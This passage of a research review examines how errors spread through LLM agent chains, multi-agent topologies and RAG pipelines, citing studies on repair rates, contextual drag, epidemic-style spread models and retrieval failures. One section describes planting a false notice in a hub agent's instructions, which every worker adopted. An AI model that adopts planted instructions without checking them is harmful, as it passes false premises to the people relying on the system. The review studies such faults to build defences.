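| 10.6% | The three miss rates multiplied together | None (a calculation) |

Singh and Pawar multiply the three miss rates, which they call escape probabilities, to predict the share of errors that survive. They attribute the gap between the predicted 10.6% and the measured 16.2% to numbers that agents had rounded or reformatted. But the multiplication assumes that the checks miss errors independently, and they didn't. If they had, the second and third checks would have caught 57% of the errors that got past the first, but they caught about 6%, raising the total share caught from 75.4% to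 76.9%. Measured survival was 16.2%, even though 23.1% of errors passed every check, because later agents dropped some of those errors or the evaluation could not match them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the end check, because no agent came after it to correct the errors it flagged. Error survival could therefore hardly have changed. In the first experiment, gpt-4o and the program together still found 76.3% of the errors in the final report. A final check that sent the report back for revision might have removed many of them, but Singh and Pawar did not test one.

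They also recommend investing in the first check before the others, but did not test it alone. That check flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% of the altered figures were still in the analyst's output. The share fell to 24.6% only after the second check, in the writer's output. The second check may therefore have contributed more than its few new detections suggest.

In 32.7% of the cases that the checks caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one. The average quality score was also lower, at 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the version with an end check. However, the quality judge did not have the true figures, so it gave no credit for accuracy.

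### A chain in which errors shrink

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful result in *Hallucination Cascade*. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten general topics such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The models made the errors themselves, and each later agent saw the original prompt and all earlier outputs.

The researchers split each answer into individual claims and scored the claims from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning less factual support. The score combined similarity to reference facts with a language model's judgement. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

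Factual accuracy in the three-agent chains also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Both scores can fall together because an agent can lower its hallucination score by leaving things out. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of the tracked claims were corrected and 19.4% became less wrong, while 21.3% stayed wrong and 7.3% got worse. A further 11.4% disappeared, and 3.8% were true claims that the next agent distorted or needlessly removed.

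Part of the improvement may be due to which model went last. GPT-5.3's average score in the main experiment equals the average for all first agents to the last reported digit, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the average for all third agents. GPT-5.3 therefore seems to have always gone first and LLaMA always third. If LLaMA's answers tend to score lower regardless of position, the score would fall along the chain even if no agent corrected any errors.

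A separate comparison of six model orders suggests that some real repair took place. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 as the first agent, but when it went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two models. Seeing earlier drafts therefore seems to account for more than half of the improvement in the main experiment. Accuracy in the chains ending with GPT-5.3 was 0.789 or 0.791, almost the same as the single-agent baseline of 0.792, so the loss of accuracy in the main experiment may be due more to LLaMA than to the length of the chain.

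### Why the two studies differ

The two studies' results conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, the number of errors fell along the chain without an outside check. Singh and Pawar mainly warn that the remaining errors become harder to find, and Jamshidi and colleagues did not measure how hard errors were to find.

One possible reason for the rest of the difference is that Singh and Pawar injected errors and Jamshidi and colleagues did not. Injected errors may be harder to repair, because Singh and Pawar's altered figures were often plausible, while a second model may recognise another model's natural mistakes on a familiar topic. Two other effects of injection should work in the opposite direction, making errors look less persistent. Every tracked claim starts out wrong, so by the recurrence above the measured error can only fall, and the measurement leaves out errors that later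 agents introduce. Neither study tested both kinds of error in the same chain. Jamshidi and colleagues planned runs with injected errors, as well as chains of five and seven agents, but their paper gives no results for them.

There is better evidence that later agents need access to the original material. In Bu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, including the original problem in later calls recovered much of the lost accuracy. *Visual Multi-Agent System* reports a similar effect with images, where later agents amplified one agent's error because they relied too much on its text for information about the picture.

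Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, however, started with only a prompt about a general topic, and the agents had no document to consult. A later agent could correct a mistake about photosynthesis from its parametric knowledge, the information stored in its weights, but it would be much less likely to know one company's costs in a particular year. The repair rate *c* therefore probably depends on whether an agent can check a claim against a document or its own knowledge.

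### Repeated rewriting

If an agent has neither, *c* should be close to zero and losses should accumulate. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models of seven to nine billion parameters translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item originally reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car. When the other language was Thai, a bus was fined in the tenth version. In the hundredth, a small car received compensation after colliding with a rock, and there was an explosion.

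Translation through French, German or Dutch did much less damage than translation through Thai. With four intermediate languages and two models, the factuality score had dropped to 0.054 by the tenth round and was 0.04 at the hundredth, so nearly all the loss came early. Lowering the randomness of the output almost to zero largely prevented this loss. Factuality fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, probably because the text had settled into a form that the model could reproduce. Stricter instructions also reduced the loss.

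Larger and more recent models lose less content, but they still lose a lot. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, such as accounting ledgers and music notation. Each model made an edit and then reversed it in a separate session, repeating this with other edits for ten round trips. A perfect model would have returned the original document. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the models preserved. Newer models are now available and may do better.

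Here too, compounding the loss from the first round trip predicted the final score poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8% after one round trip, which would compound to 72% after ten, but it scored 80.9%. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 73.1%, compared with a predicted 55%. The losses were smaller than predicted possibly because some later errors fell on content that was already damaged.

Scores after the first round trip did not reliably predict the final ranking. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 began almost level, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but ended at 48.3% and 64.1%. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, which fits loss at a few key points better than steady decline.

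### A model that reads its own errors

Errors can also spread through the work of a single model, because at each step it reads what it wrote before. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

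To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Larger models handled long, correct histories better, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error. In the recurrence, *i* then rises as errors accumulate, and so does the level at which the error rate settles.

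They also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled this pattern. They caution that such judgements are subjective.

Reasoning before answering seemed to solve the problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Models without reasoning did better when they were shown only the most recent turns.

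Later work found that reasoning does not always protect a model from errors in its input. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models hard problems along with one or two incorrect solutions, and told them to verify each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong solution reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, it gradually became less accurate.

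This result may differ from Sinha and colleagues' because the models read different material. Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models saw only earlier totals, which they could ignore, whereas Cheng and colleagues gave models full solutions with instructions to examine them. The second setup is closer to a handoff between agents. It complicates the case for showing later agents everything because, although the original source can help an agent repair an error, a complete wrong draft can lead it to make a similar one.

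A model that usually solves a problem correctly may still fail when it sees earlier wrong answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on the same problems with and without two earlier wrong answers in view. The two accuracies were barely related for GPT-4.1, with a rank correlation of 0.13, while the correlation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.73.

Trying to fix a mistake by deleting it from the agent's history can remove useful information. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studies small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, points out that clearing the history also discards the diagnosis. Deleting the record of an action doesn't undo the action, either. If the calendar agent has entered a wrong date, clearing that step leaves the date in the calendar, and the agent may no longer know to fix it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds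 the Error* (2026) varied the history and the state of the environment separately, and found that cleaning the history made matters worse in cases like this.

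## Does the pattern of connections decide how far an error spreads?

The topology, or pattern of connections, only partly decides how far an error spreads. It determines which agents an error can reach and how soon. Whether those agents accept the error depends on how they treat what they read and on whether any of them has another source for the same fact. Studies that compare topologies disagree about which one handles errors best, and whether agents have another source explains much of the disagreement.

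### Where an error can stop and where it can spread

Suppose a team is working on the contract from the earlier examples, and one agent misreads a deadline of 8 March as 3 March.

In a chain, each agent that receives a wrong date could notice it, but an agent that sees only the last message has nothing to compare the date with.

In a hub with workers, an orchestrator that gives two workers the same page can detect an error if they report different dates. If it gives each worker a different page, it receives only one date for each page and can't check it any better than an agent in a chain could. The orchestrator is the worst place for a mistake to start, because every worker takes instructions from it.

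In an all-to-all team, every agent reads every other agent's messages. If one agent gives a wrong date, every other agent has a chance to catch it, but the error also reaches all of them within a round. If three agents then repeat the date, a fourth may mistake the repetition for three independent confirmations.

Independent agents don't read each other's work, so an error can't spread from one to another, but no agent can correct another's mistake either. Whether a mistake reaches the final result depends on how the system combines their outputs. A hybrid team has a hub, but its workers also exchange some messages directly.

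### Teams with planted faults

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested teams by either rewriting an agent's profile so that it kept making mistakes or inserting errors into its messages. Accuracy fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, which have a hub, by 10.5% in flat teams, whose members talk as equals, and by 23.7% in chains. The order was the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and with both methods.

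Huang and colleagues credit the agent at the top of the hierarchy, which always received several versions of an answer from agents doing the same subtask. That explanation depends on duplicated work as much as on hierarchy, because a hub whose workers each did a different subtask would receive only one version of each answer.

*When Messages Go Wrong*, a later study, found a different order. Flat teams still succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a communication fault, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchical teams. The flat team had a second source because an extra direct connection carried a worker's evidence to the agents that needed it, while in the other two designs those agents had only the faulty message. When the fault damaged the information before the paths divided, the flat team's advantage over the hierarchical one shrank to between 17.5% and 29.4%.

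The extra connection did little to reduce silent failures, meaning those that nobody noticed. In a matched set of runs, 32.1% of the flat team's runs failed, compared with about 95% for the other two designs. But 51.6% of the flat team's failures were silent, compared with about 18% of the others'. Multiplying these figures gives a silent failure in about 17% of all runs for each design, so the flat team mainly avoided failures that the system would have detected.

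This study tested different faults from Huang and colleagues' work and used the same labels for different designs, so it is not a replication. The labels "hierarchical" and "flat" therefore aren't enough to predict how well a team will handle faults. It is more useful to ask whether the agent that needs a fact can get it by two routes, and whether one fault can damage both.

### Five designs on six benchmarks

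Kim and colleagues instead let agents make their own mistakes. The current version of their study covers 260 configurations, which combine six benchmarks, models from three companies and five designs (a single agent and four kinds of team).

On financial analysis, a hub with workers did 80.8% better than a single agent, the largest gain. The largest loss was 70.0%, for independent agents on the Minecraft crafting tasks. On average across all benchmarks and team designs, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

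The task mattered at least as much as how the agents were connected. Every kind of team gained at least 57% on financial analysis, where the questions split into parts that agents can work on in parallel. All of them lost at least 39% on the crafting tasks, where each step changes the inventory that the next step depends on.

Some of the losses may have little to do with errors spreading. The agents in a team had to share a token budget the same size as a single agent's, and the hybrid team used 44.3 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for one agent. Kim and colleagues argue that this left too few tokens for reasoning.

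The connections had some effect on the kinds of error that occurred. The rate of omissions, where an agent fails to use something already established, was 15.8–25.2% with a single agent. A hub reduced this to 8.3% and all-to-all exchange to 11.2%, while independent agents stayed at 24.1%. But adding connections to a hub, as in the hybrid team, created new opportunities for other kinds of error. The hybrid team's rate of accumulated numerical errors was 26.4%, compared with 20.9–24.1% for the single agent, and its rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages, was 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for a plain hub.

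### What the 17-fold figure measures

The study is best known for its error amplification figures of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a hub with workers. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reported that independent agents "can amplify errors up to ~17×" when mistakes spread unchecked.

A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so a team of independent agents that failed on every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. The 17-fold figure therefore cannot be a ratio of their failure rates.

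The study's older version, which Kim and colleagues summarised for a wider audience in January 2026, made this misreading easy because it defined amplification as the team's failure probability divided by the single agent's. The current version separates that task-level ratio from a trace-level one. The well-known figures are trace-level ratios, which come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' traces rather than a count of failed tasks.

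The task-level ratio follows from the mean success rates. Independent agents succeeded on 0.370 of tasks and a single agent on 0.466, so the ratio is

(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 / 0.534 ≈ 1.18

Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The same calculation for the other designs gives values close to 1.

| Design | Mean success | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level amplification |
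|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.466 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 0.370 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| All-to-all | 0.477 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hub with workers | 0.463 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 0.452 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The all-to-all team has the second-highest trace-level amplification but also the highest success rate, so trace-level amplification is a poor predictor of success. Kim and colleagues also report that designs in which agents check each other reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average. A team with a hub can therefore show 4.4-fold error amplification on one measure and a reduction in errors on another.

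The results varied by task. Independent agents failed 1.92 times as often as a single agent on the crafting tasks, but only about 0.7 times as often on financial analysis. The single agent's mean of 0.466 matches the study's four original benchmarks rather than all six, but including the other two would barely change the average ratio.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether trace-level amplification helped to predict success in a regression that controlled for the other coordination measures. It did not (p = 0.658), and they conclude that efficiency and overhead better explain the differences between designs. This is weak evidence that amplification is harmless, because the regression uses a single value per design, across all benchmarks, for each of amplification, overhead, message density and efficiency. With only five designs, it can hardly separate the effects of these measures.

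"Unchecked propagation" also fits this design poorly, because the agents never read each other's output and an agent's error could only go straight into the final result. The system joined the agents' outputs without a vote, so two correct agents could not outvote a wrong one. The 17.2 figure therefore does not apply to ensembles that vote, which a later section covers.

With newer models, independent agents did not always do worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues tested three models that they had not used to fit their regression on a web-research benchmark. Independent agents did 22.2% worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2, but 11.1% better with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 5.9% better with Gemini 3.0 Flash. The regression predicted that the hybrid team would be the best design for all three models, but that design was not the best for any of them.

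### A model of how an error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, study how one false claim spreads much as epidemiologists study an infection. They track which agents adopt the claim, counting an agent if it uses the claim as a premise but not if it only mentions the claim to reject it.

Let *x*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*. Let *q* be the probability that an agent adopts it from one message by an agent that already has, and let *r* be the recovery rate, the probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round. Then

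*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *r*) *x*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *x*ᵢ(*t*)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *q* *x*ⱼ(*t*))]

where the product runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The first term covers agents that had the claim and kept it. The second covers agents that did not have it and adopted it from at least one of the agents they read. The model treats each message as a separate, independent chance of adoption.

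While few agents have adopted the claim, the equation is nearly linear, and a single number summarises the topology. Write the connections as a matrix with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if agent *i* reads agent *j*, and 0 otherwise. Let λ be its largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the connections feed an error back into the team. If every agent reads the same number of others, λ is simply that number. Early on, the expected number of adopters grows by a factor of about 1 − *r* + *q*λ per round, so the claim spreads if

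*q*λ > *r*

In an all-to-all team of five, each agent reads four others, so λ = 4 and the claim spreads if 4*q* > *r*. Since *r* cannot exceed 1, no recovery rate can prevent early growth once *q* is above 0.25.

For such a team, Xie and colleagues estimated *q* at 0.37 and *r* at 0.025. The growth factor is then 1 − 0.025 + 4 × 0.37, or about 2.46. If one agent starts with the claim, the full equation gives these expected shares of the team:

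| Round | Share that has adopted the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 49% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 92% |

Applying the growth factor a second time would give more than 100%, so in a team this small the "early" phase lasts one round. The condition still shows how much the agents would have to improve. At this recovery rate, *q* would have to fall below 0.00625 to stop the growth, so an agent could accept fewer than about one false message in 160.

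### What the condition misses in a chain

Under this condition, no error should spread along a one-way chain, because the chain has λ = 0 and 0 > *r* is never true. But when Xie and colleagues ran a one-way chain of five agents for five rounds, the tracked item reached 92% of the agents.

The two results are compatible because λ describes growth that can sustain itself, which requires a loop. The loop returns an error to agents it has already passed, where it may spread to those that did not adopt it the first time. A one-way chain has no loop, so the error passes along it once and the run ends before the long-term behaviour matters.

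In a single pass, how far an error spreads depends on whether it survives each handoff, as in the previous section. Xie and colleagues estimated *q*, the probability that it does, at 0.92 for the chain. If no agent recovers, an error at the start has a chance of 0.92⁴, or about 72%, of reaching the fifth agent.

The same applies to any system without loops, including a hub that collects its workers' reports once and never replies, so the condition is useful only for teams that exchange messages over several rounds.

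The evidence for the model is also weaker than its close fit suggests. To estimate *q* and *r*, Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless codeword and counted an agent as affected if it repeated the word exactly, which measures copying rather than the use of a false premise. For each topology, they ran 20 trials and fitted the two parameters to an average curve with only four points. Many other models could probably fit that curve as well.

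The estimates of *q* are 0.92 for the chain, 0.67 for the hub with workers and 0.37 for the all-to-all team. If *q* described only how credulous the agents are, it should not change with the wiring. It may differ because agents pay less attention to each message when they read more of them. The all-to-all team's lower *q* nearly cancels the effect of its higher λ. With five agents, λ is 2 for the hub and 4 for the all-to-all team, but *q*λ is 1.34 for the hub and 1.48 for the all-to-all team. Developers who compared the two designs by λ alone would expect a much bigger difference.

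### Errors that start at the hub

Where an error starts can matter more than the shape of the network. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues took two frameworks that use a hub with workers and planted an outdated but plausible notice in one agent's instructions, saying that a data source had changed.

| Framework | Adoption when the error starts at the hub | Adoption when it starts at a worker |
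|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

The spreading model alone does not explain this gap, because it uses one value of *q* for every connection. With the fitted value of 0.67 and no recovery, a worker's error would reach more than 80% of a five-agent team within three rounds. The low figures for workers suggest that messages to the hub and messages from it have very different effects. A likely reason is that workers receive the hub's messages as instructions, while the hub receives theirs as reports it can ignore.

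This makes the hub the obvious place for a check, though a check there doesn't help if the hub's own instructions are wrong. Including a reviewing agent did not reliably help either. Xie and colleagues planted the notice at the entry point of six frameworks that each had one. In five, every agent adopted the notice, and in the sixth, a one-pass chain, an average of 89.2% did.

### Predicting spread from each agent's behaviour

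A single *q* cannot distinguish a careful agent from a careless one. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead measure how each agent responds to a disturbance and use those measurements to calculate the effect on the whole system. They call this method REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

The method starts with pairs of runs on the same question that are identical except for a small edit to the input of one, such as a changed date. A separate language model, the observer, compares the two runs at every agent and scores how far the inputs differ and how far the outputs differ. It gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error: factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task.

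The researchers then fit two linear maps for each agent. The first predicts the change in the agent's input from the original disturbance and the changes in the outputs it reads. The second predicts the change in the agent's output from the change in its input. Fitting them separately shows whether the agent's input changed a lot or the agent amplified a small change.

Finally, REPA links the maps in the order the agents run. Each agent's predicted output feeds the prediction for the next, so REPA needs only the size of the original disturbance. If agents exchange messages over several rounds, REPA treats each round as a separate step, which lets it handle loops.

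In a made-up case with one kind of error, a disturbance of 0.5 reaches the reading agent, which passes on 0.8 of it, so its output changes by 0.4. The calendar agent passes on half of that, or 0.2. The reminder agent reads both outputs. Its input changes by 0.3 times the reading agent's change plus 0.6 times the calendar agent's, which is 0.24, and it passes this on in full. If the developers improve the calendar agent so that it passes on only a tenth of what it receives, the final change falls to 0.144. Further improvements to the calendar agent can't bring it below 0.12, because the reminder agent still receives that much error directly from the reading agent.

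Yu and colleagues tested six team designs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They checked whether REPA could rank the test conditions by how strongly the final output responded to a disturbance. REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.84 across three models, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. A direct regression, which predicts the final change from the original disturbance and ignores the steps between, averaged 0.47.

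REPA did much less well at predicting the size of the response. Its mean absolute error was 0.22–0.24, compared with 0.25–0.26 for the direct regression. On ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions that Yu and colleagues built from seven subjects and three existing question sets, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81, while the error in size ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. For questions about photosynthesis, REPA ranked the conditions well (0.82), but its predictions of size were off by 0.39 on average.

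The comparison with direct regression also favours REPA for a reason unrelated to linking the maps. In some test conditions, every agent that reads the shared input received the disturbance, and in others only one agent did. REPA accounts for which case applies, but the direct regression used one map for both, although their effects differ greatly. In the experiments with factual errors, disturbing the shared input lowered accuracy by 16–27 percentage points on average, compared with about 2–4 points for disturbing one agent's input. A regression with a separate map for each case would have been a fairer comparison.

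The number of agents that read the error at its source made a large difference to accuracy however the agents were connected, but the pattern of connections mattered too. When the older 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 filled every role instead of the smaller of the two Qwen3.5 models, disturbing a shared input cut the all-to-all team's accuracy from 0.38 to 0.08. The accuracy of a team that worked in rounds of feedback fell only from 0.34 to 0.28.

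### Using the predictions to repair a team

Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose where to add evidence. They retrieved documents for each question and gave them only to one agent that REPA had selected. Compared with no retrieval, this raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and used 16% more tokens. Compared with giving the documents to every agent, it used only 55–60% as many tokens. Its accuracy in that comparison was 4 points higher with the largest of the three models, 2 points lower with the smallest, and more than 2 points lower with the third.

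The 19-point gain mostly shows that evidence helps. It does not show that REPA chose the right agent, because the experiment had no version that gave the same documents to one agent chosen at random.

In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues disabled one or two agents in each team and allowed a single repair, which restored one agent's original instructions. Using REPA to choose the agent raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, close to the 0.32 of an intact team. Choosing an agent at random, always choosing the last one, and choosing the one whose output had changed most all did worse. However, a disabled agent returned only a placeholder, which is much easier to locate than a plausible wrong date.

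REPA's maps are linear, so doubling a disturbance doubles the predicted response. REPA therefore cannot describe an agent that ignores a claim from one other agent but accepts it from three. The maps also contain no negative numbers, so a change arriving by one route can never cancel a change arriving by another. An orchestrator does something close to this cancelling when it compares two reports and rejects the wrong one, and that was the main protection in Huang and colleagues' hierarchical teams.

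The tests covered three Qwen models and teams with fixed workflows, so they don't show whether REPA works for mixed teams or for agents that decide during a run whom to consult. The observer that scored the changes received information about the planted errors, though it was instructed not to use that information as evidence. Yu and colleagues later checked an observer against GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found good agreement on factual errors, but they caution that this check used a different scoring method and does not validate the scores behind REPA's predictions.

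## Why can a system retrieve the right document and still answer wrongly?

Single-pass RAG, the simplest form of RAG, searches once and then writes an answer. That answer can be wrong even when the retriever finds the right document and the generator reads well. One reason is that the generator usually sees only a few passages from the document. Another is that it can also draw on its parametric knowledge.

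### One question through the pipeline

Suppose an employee with eight years' service asks how much unused leave they can keep after a transfer to the Leeds office. One paragraph of the staff handbook lets employees who transfer keep up to ten days. The next paragraph raises the limit to fifteen for anyone with more than five years' service.

Before any search, the system splits the handbook into short passages, or chunks. If the split falls between the two paragraphs, the second passage gives a limit of fifteen days without mentioning leave or transfers. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) describe a real case from a system they built to resemble those used in industry. The system was asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred to the Philippines only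 as "the country", so the retriever gave it a low score, and the system gave a vague answer about location and climate.

Splitting documents into passages can remove an answer. Muthyam discarded leftover passages of about 20 tokens or fewer, as many systems do. With 80-token passages, this removed the answers to 23 of 500 questions before the search began, compared with three for 140-token passages.

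The system then converts the question and each passage into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and retrieves the passages closest to the question. Shared names and topics strongly affect closeness. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) examined two retrievers of this kind and found that nouns and proper names made up more than 70% of the most influential words for one and about 50% for the other. A passage about moving expenses for staff transferring to Leeds might therefore score higher than the rule about leave.

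Many systems next use a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages and keeps the best ones. This step can discard a passage the answer needs. One of Leung and colleagues' questions asked which of two defendants had received the longer sentence. The retriever found both sentences, but the reranker put one below the cut-off, and the system answered that the context did not mention it. Muthyam's reranker had little effect, possibly because it used almost the same similarity signal as the retriever.

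The system then puts the remaining passages into a prompt with the question and some instructions, leaving out whatever exceeds the length limit. When the generator writes the answer, it may mix up facts about different people or treat missing information as evidence that something did not happen. In another of Leung and colleagues' cases, the passages covered a company's activities in 2018 but did not mention fundraising. The generator answered that the company had raised no funds that December, when it should have replied that it could not answer.

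In the leave example, the system would probably answer ten days. The handbook contains that figure, so the answer looks well supported, but it's wrong for this employee.

### Similar text may not be sufficient

A retriever of this kind scores each passage separately by its similarity to the question, but the generator needs sufficient context, meaning passages that together contain everything required for a definite answer. Five passages that all state the ten-day limit would score well and still be insufficient for someone with eight years' service. Retrieval failed in this way for one of Leung and colleagues' questions, which asked about financing at two companies. All the top-ranked passages concerned only one of them.

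Whether retrieved text is merely similar to a question or sufficient to answer it affects how researchers count errors. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) split 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 HotpotQA questions into smaller questions called facets. Three models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each facet from the retrieved text alone, from their own knowledge alone, and from both.

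Elchafei and colleagues labelled a facet "overridden" if the retriever found relevant evidence but the model relied on its own knowledge. This applied to 28.4% of the medical facets and 42.3% of the HotpotQA facets. The retriever found nothing relevant for only 7.0% of the medical facets and 5.8% of the HotpotQA facets. They conclude that the main problem is how models use evidence, and that failed retrieval matters much less.

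Elchafei and colleagues' worked example suggests another explanation. The question was which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl later won the Heisman Trophy. For the facet about who had played, the best passage had a similarity of 0.82, but the score for how well any passage supported the model's answer was 0.00. The model declined to answer from the text alone and answered correctly when it could use its own knowledge. They count this as overridden evidence. But if the passages did not contain the answer, the model was right to decline, and the fault lay in retrieving similar but insufficient text. The published shares do not separate such cases from those where a model ignored a good passage.

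A system can also check whether the retrieved text is sufficient before it answers. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) turns the question into a checklist of required facts, marks those the retrieved text confirms, and searches again for the rest. For the leave question, a good checklist would include the employee's length of service. The next section covers how repeated searching can go wrong.

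### More hits, worse answers

In Muthyam's 56-run study from June 2026, described earlier, retrieving five passages instead of two found the right source more often but made the answers worse. The decline began only after the third passage.

| Passages retrieved | Right source found | Answer present in the prompt | Exactly correct answers | F1 (word overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.726 | 0.699 | 0.455 | 0.510 |
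| 3 | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.481 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.807 | 0.778 | 0.408 | 0.474 |
| 5 | 0.834 | 0.796 | 0.367 | 0.426 |

Subtracting the fourth column from the third gives the minimum share of questions for which the retrieved passages contained the answer but the generator did not reproduce it exactly. That minimum rises from 24% with two passages to 43% with five. Some of those answers may have been correct but worded differently. The retriever and generator stayed the same and only the amount of text passed between them changed, so the decline fits this report's test for a compositional failure.

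The cause of the decline is less clear. Muthyam suggests that extra passages distracted the generator or that the prompt was cut short. The passages came before the question in the prompt, so a cut at the 512-token limit of the small generator, FLAN-T5-base, could have removed the question.

Some individual results are hard to explain by distraction alone. With 140-token passages, F1 was 0.322 with four retrieved passages but 0.524 with five. A fifth passage should not help a distracted model that much, but a fixed length limit can cause abrupt jumps depending on which passages fit. With 120-token passages, retrieving five passages instead of three raised the share of prompts containing the answer from 0.766 to 0.818, the highest in the study, but lowered F1 from 0.556 to 0.242.

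The study therefore can't show that five passages are too many for a current model, which can take in far more text. By contrast, Leung and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 73.3% to 82.8% when they gave their generator more passages and also changed how they split the documents. Because they made both changes together, the benefit of the extra passages alone is unknown, but those passages clearly did not overwhelm the generator.

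Retrieved text can still distract a model. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, tested Llama 3 8B on 667 questions with a mixture of useful and irrelevant passages, and estimated how strongly each token influenced later ones inside the model. Its early layers put more weight on connections among the words of the question when it answered correctly, and connected the question sooner to wording in the passages when it answered wrongly. In the leave example, a model of this kind might settle on "transfer" and "ten days" before taking account of the eight years' service.

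Guo and colleagues then adjusted the model's attention as it generated answers, strengthening the connections within the question, weakening early connections to the passages, and strengthening later connections between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This supports their explanation, but they did not test whether other adjustments of the same size might also have helped.

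### Measuring whether the retriever and generator agree

Randl and colleagues propose Weighted Alignment between Retriever and Generator (WARG), a measure of how much the generator relies on the documents the retriever ranked highest. WARG is part of a set of tools called RAG-E.

The calculation starts with the retriever's similarity score for each document. To measure each document's influence on the answer, the researchers leave out different combinations of documents and record how the probability of the answer's words changes. A document's average effect across these combinations is its Shapley value, a game theory measure for dividing credit among contributors. A document counts as used if its share of the total positive influence is more than 1.5 times an equal share, which is more than 15% when there are ten documents.

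If the generator used *h* documents, then

WARG = (*R*ᵤ − *R*ₙ) / (*R*ₜ − *R*ᵣ)

where *R*ᵤ is the mean retriever score of the documents it used and *R*ₙ that of the documents it didn't use. *R*ₜ is the mean of the *h* highest retriever scores and *R*ᵣ the mean of the others, so the bottom of the fraction is the largest difference possible. A value of 1 means that the generator used exactly the documents the retriever ranked highest, and the minimum is −1.

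Suppose five documents have retriever scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the generator uses the first and fourth. The mean score of those two is 0.75 and the mean of the other three is about 0.67, a difference of 0.083. If the generator had used the top two, the difference would have been 0.25, so WARG is 0.083 divided by 0.25, or 0.33. If it had used only the last document, WARG would be −1.

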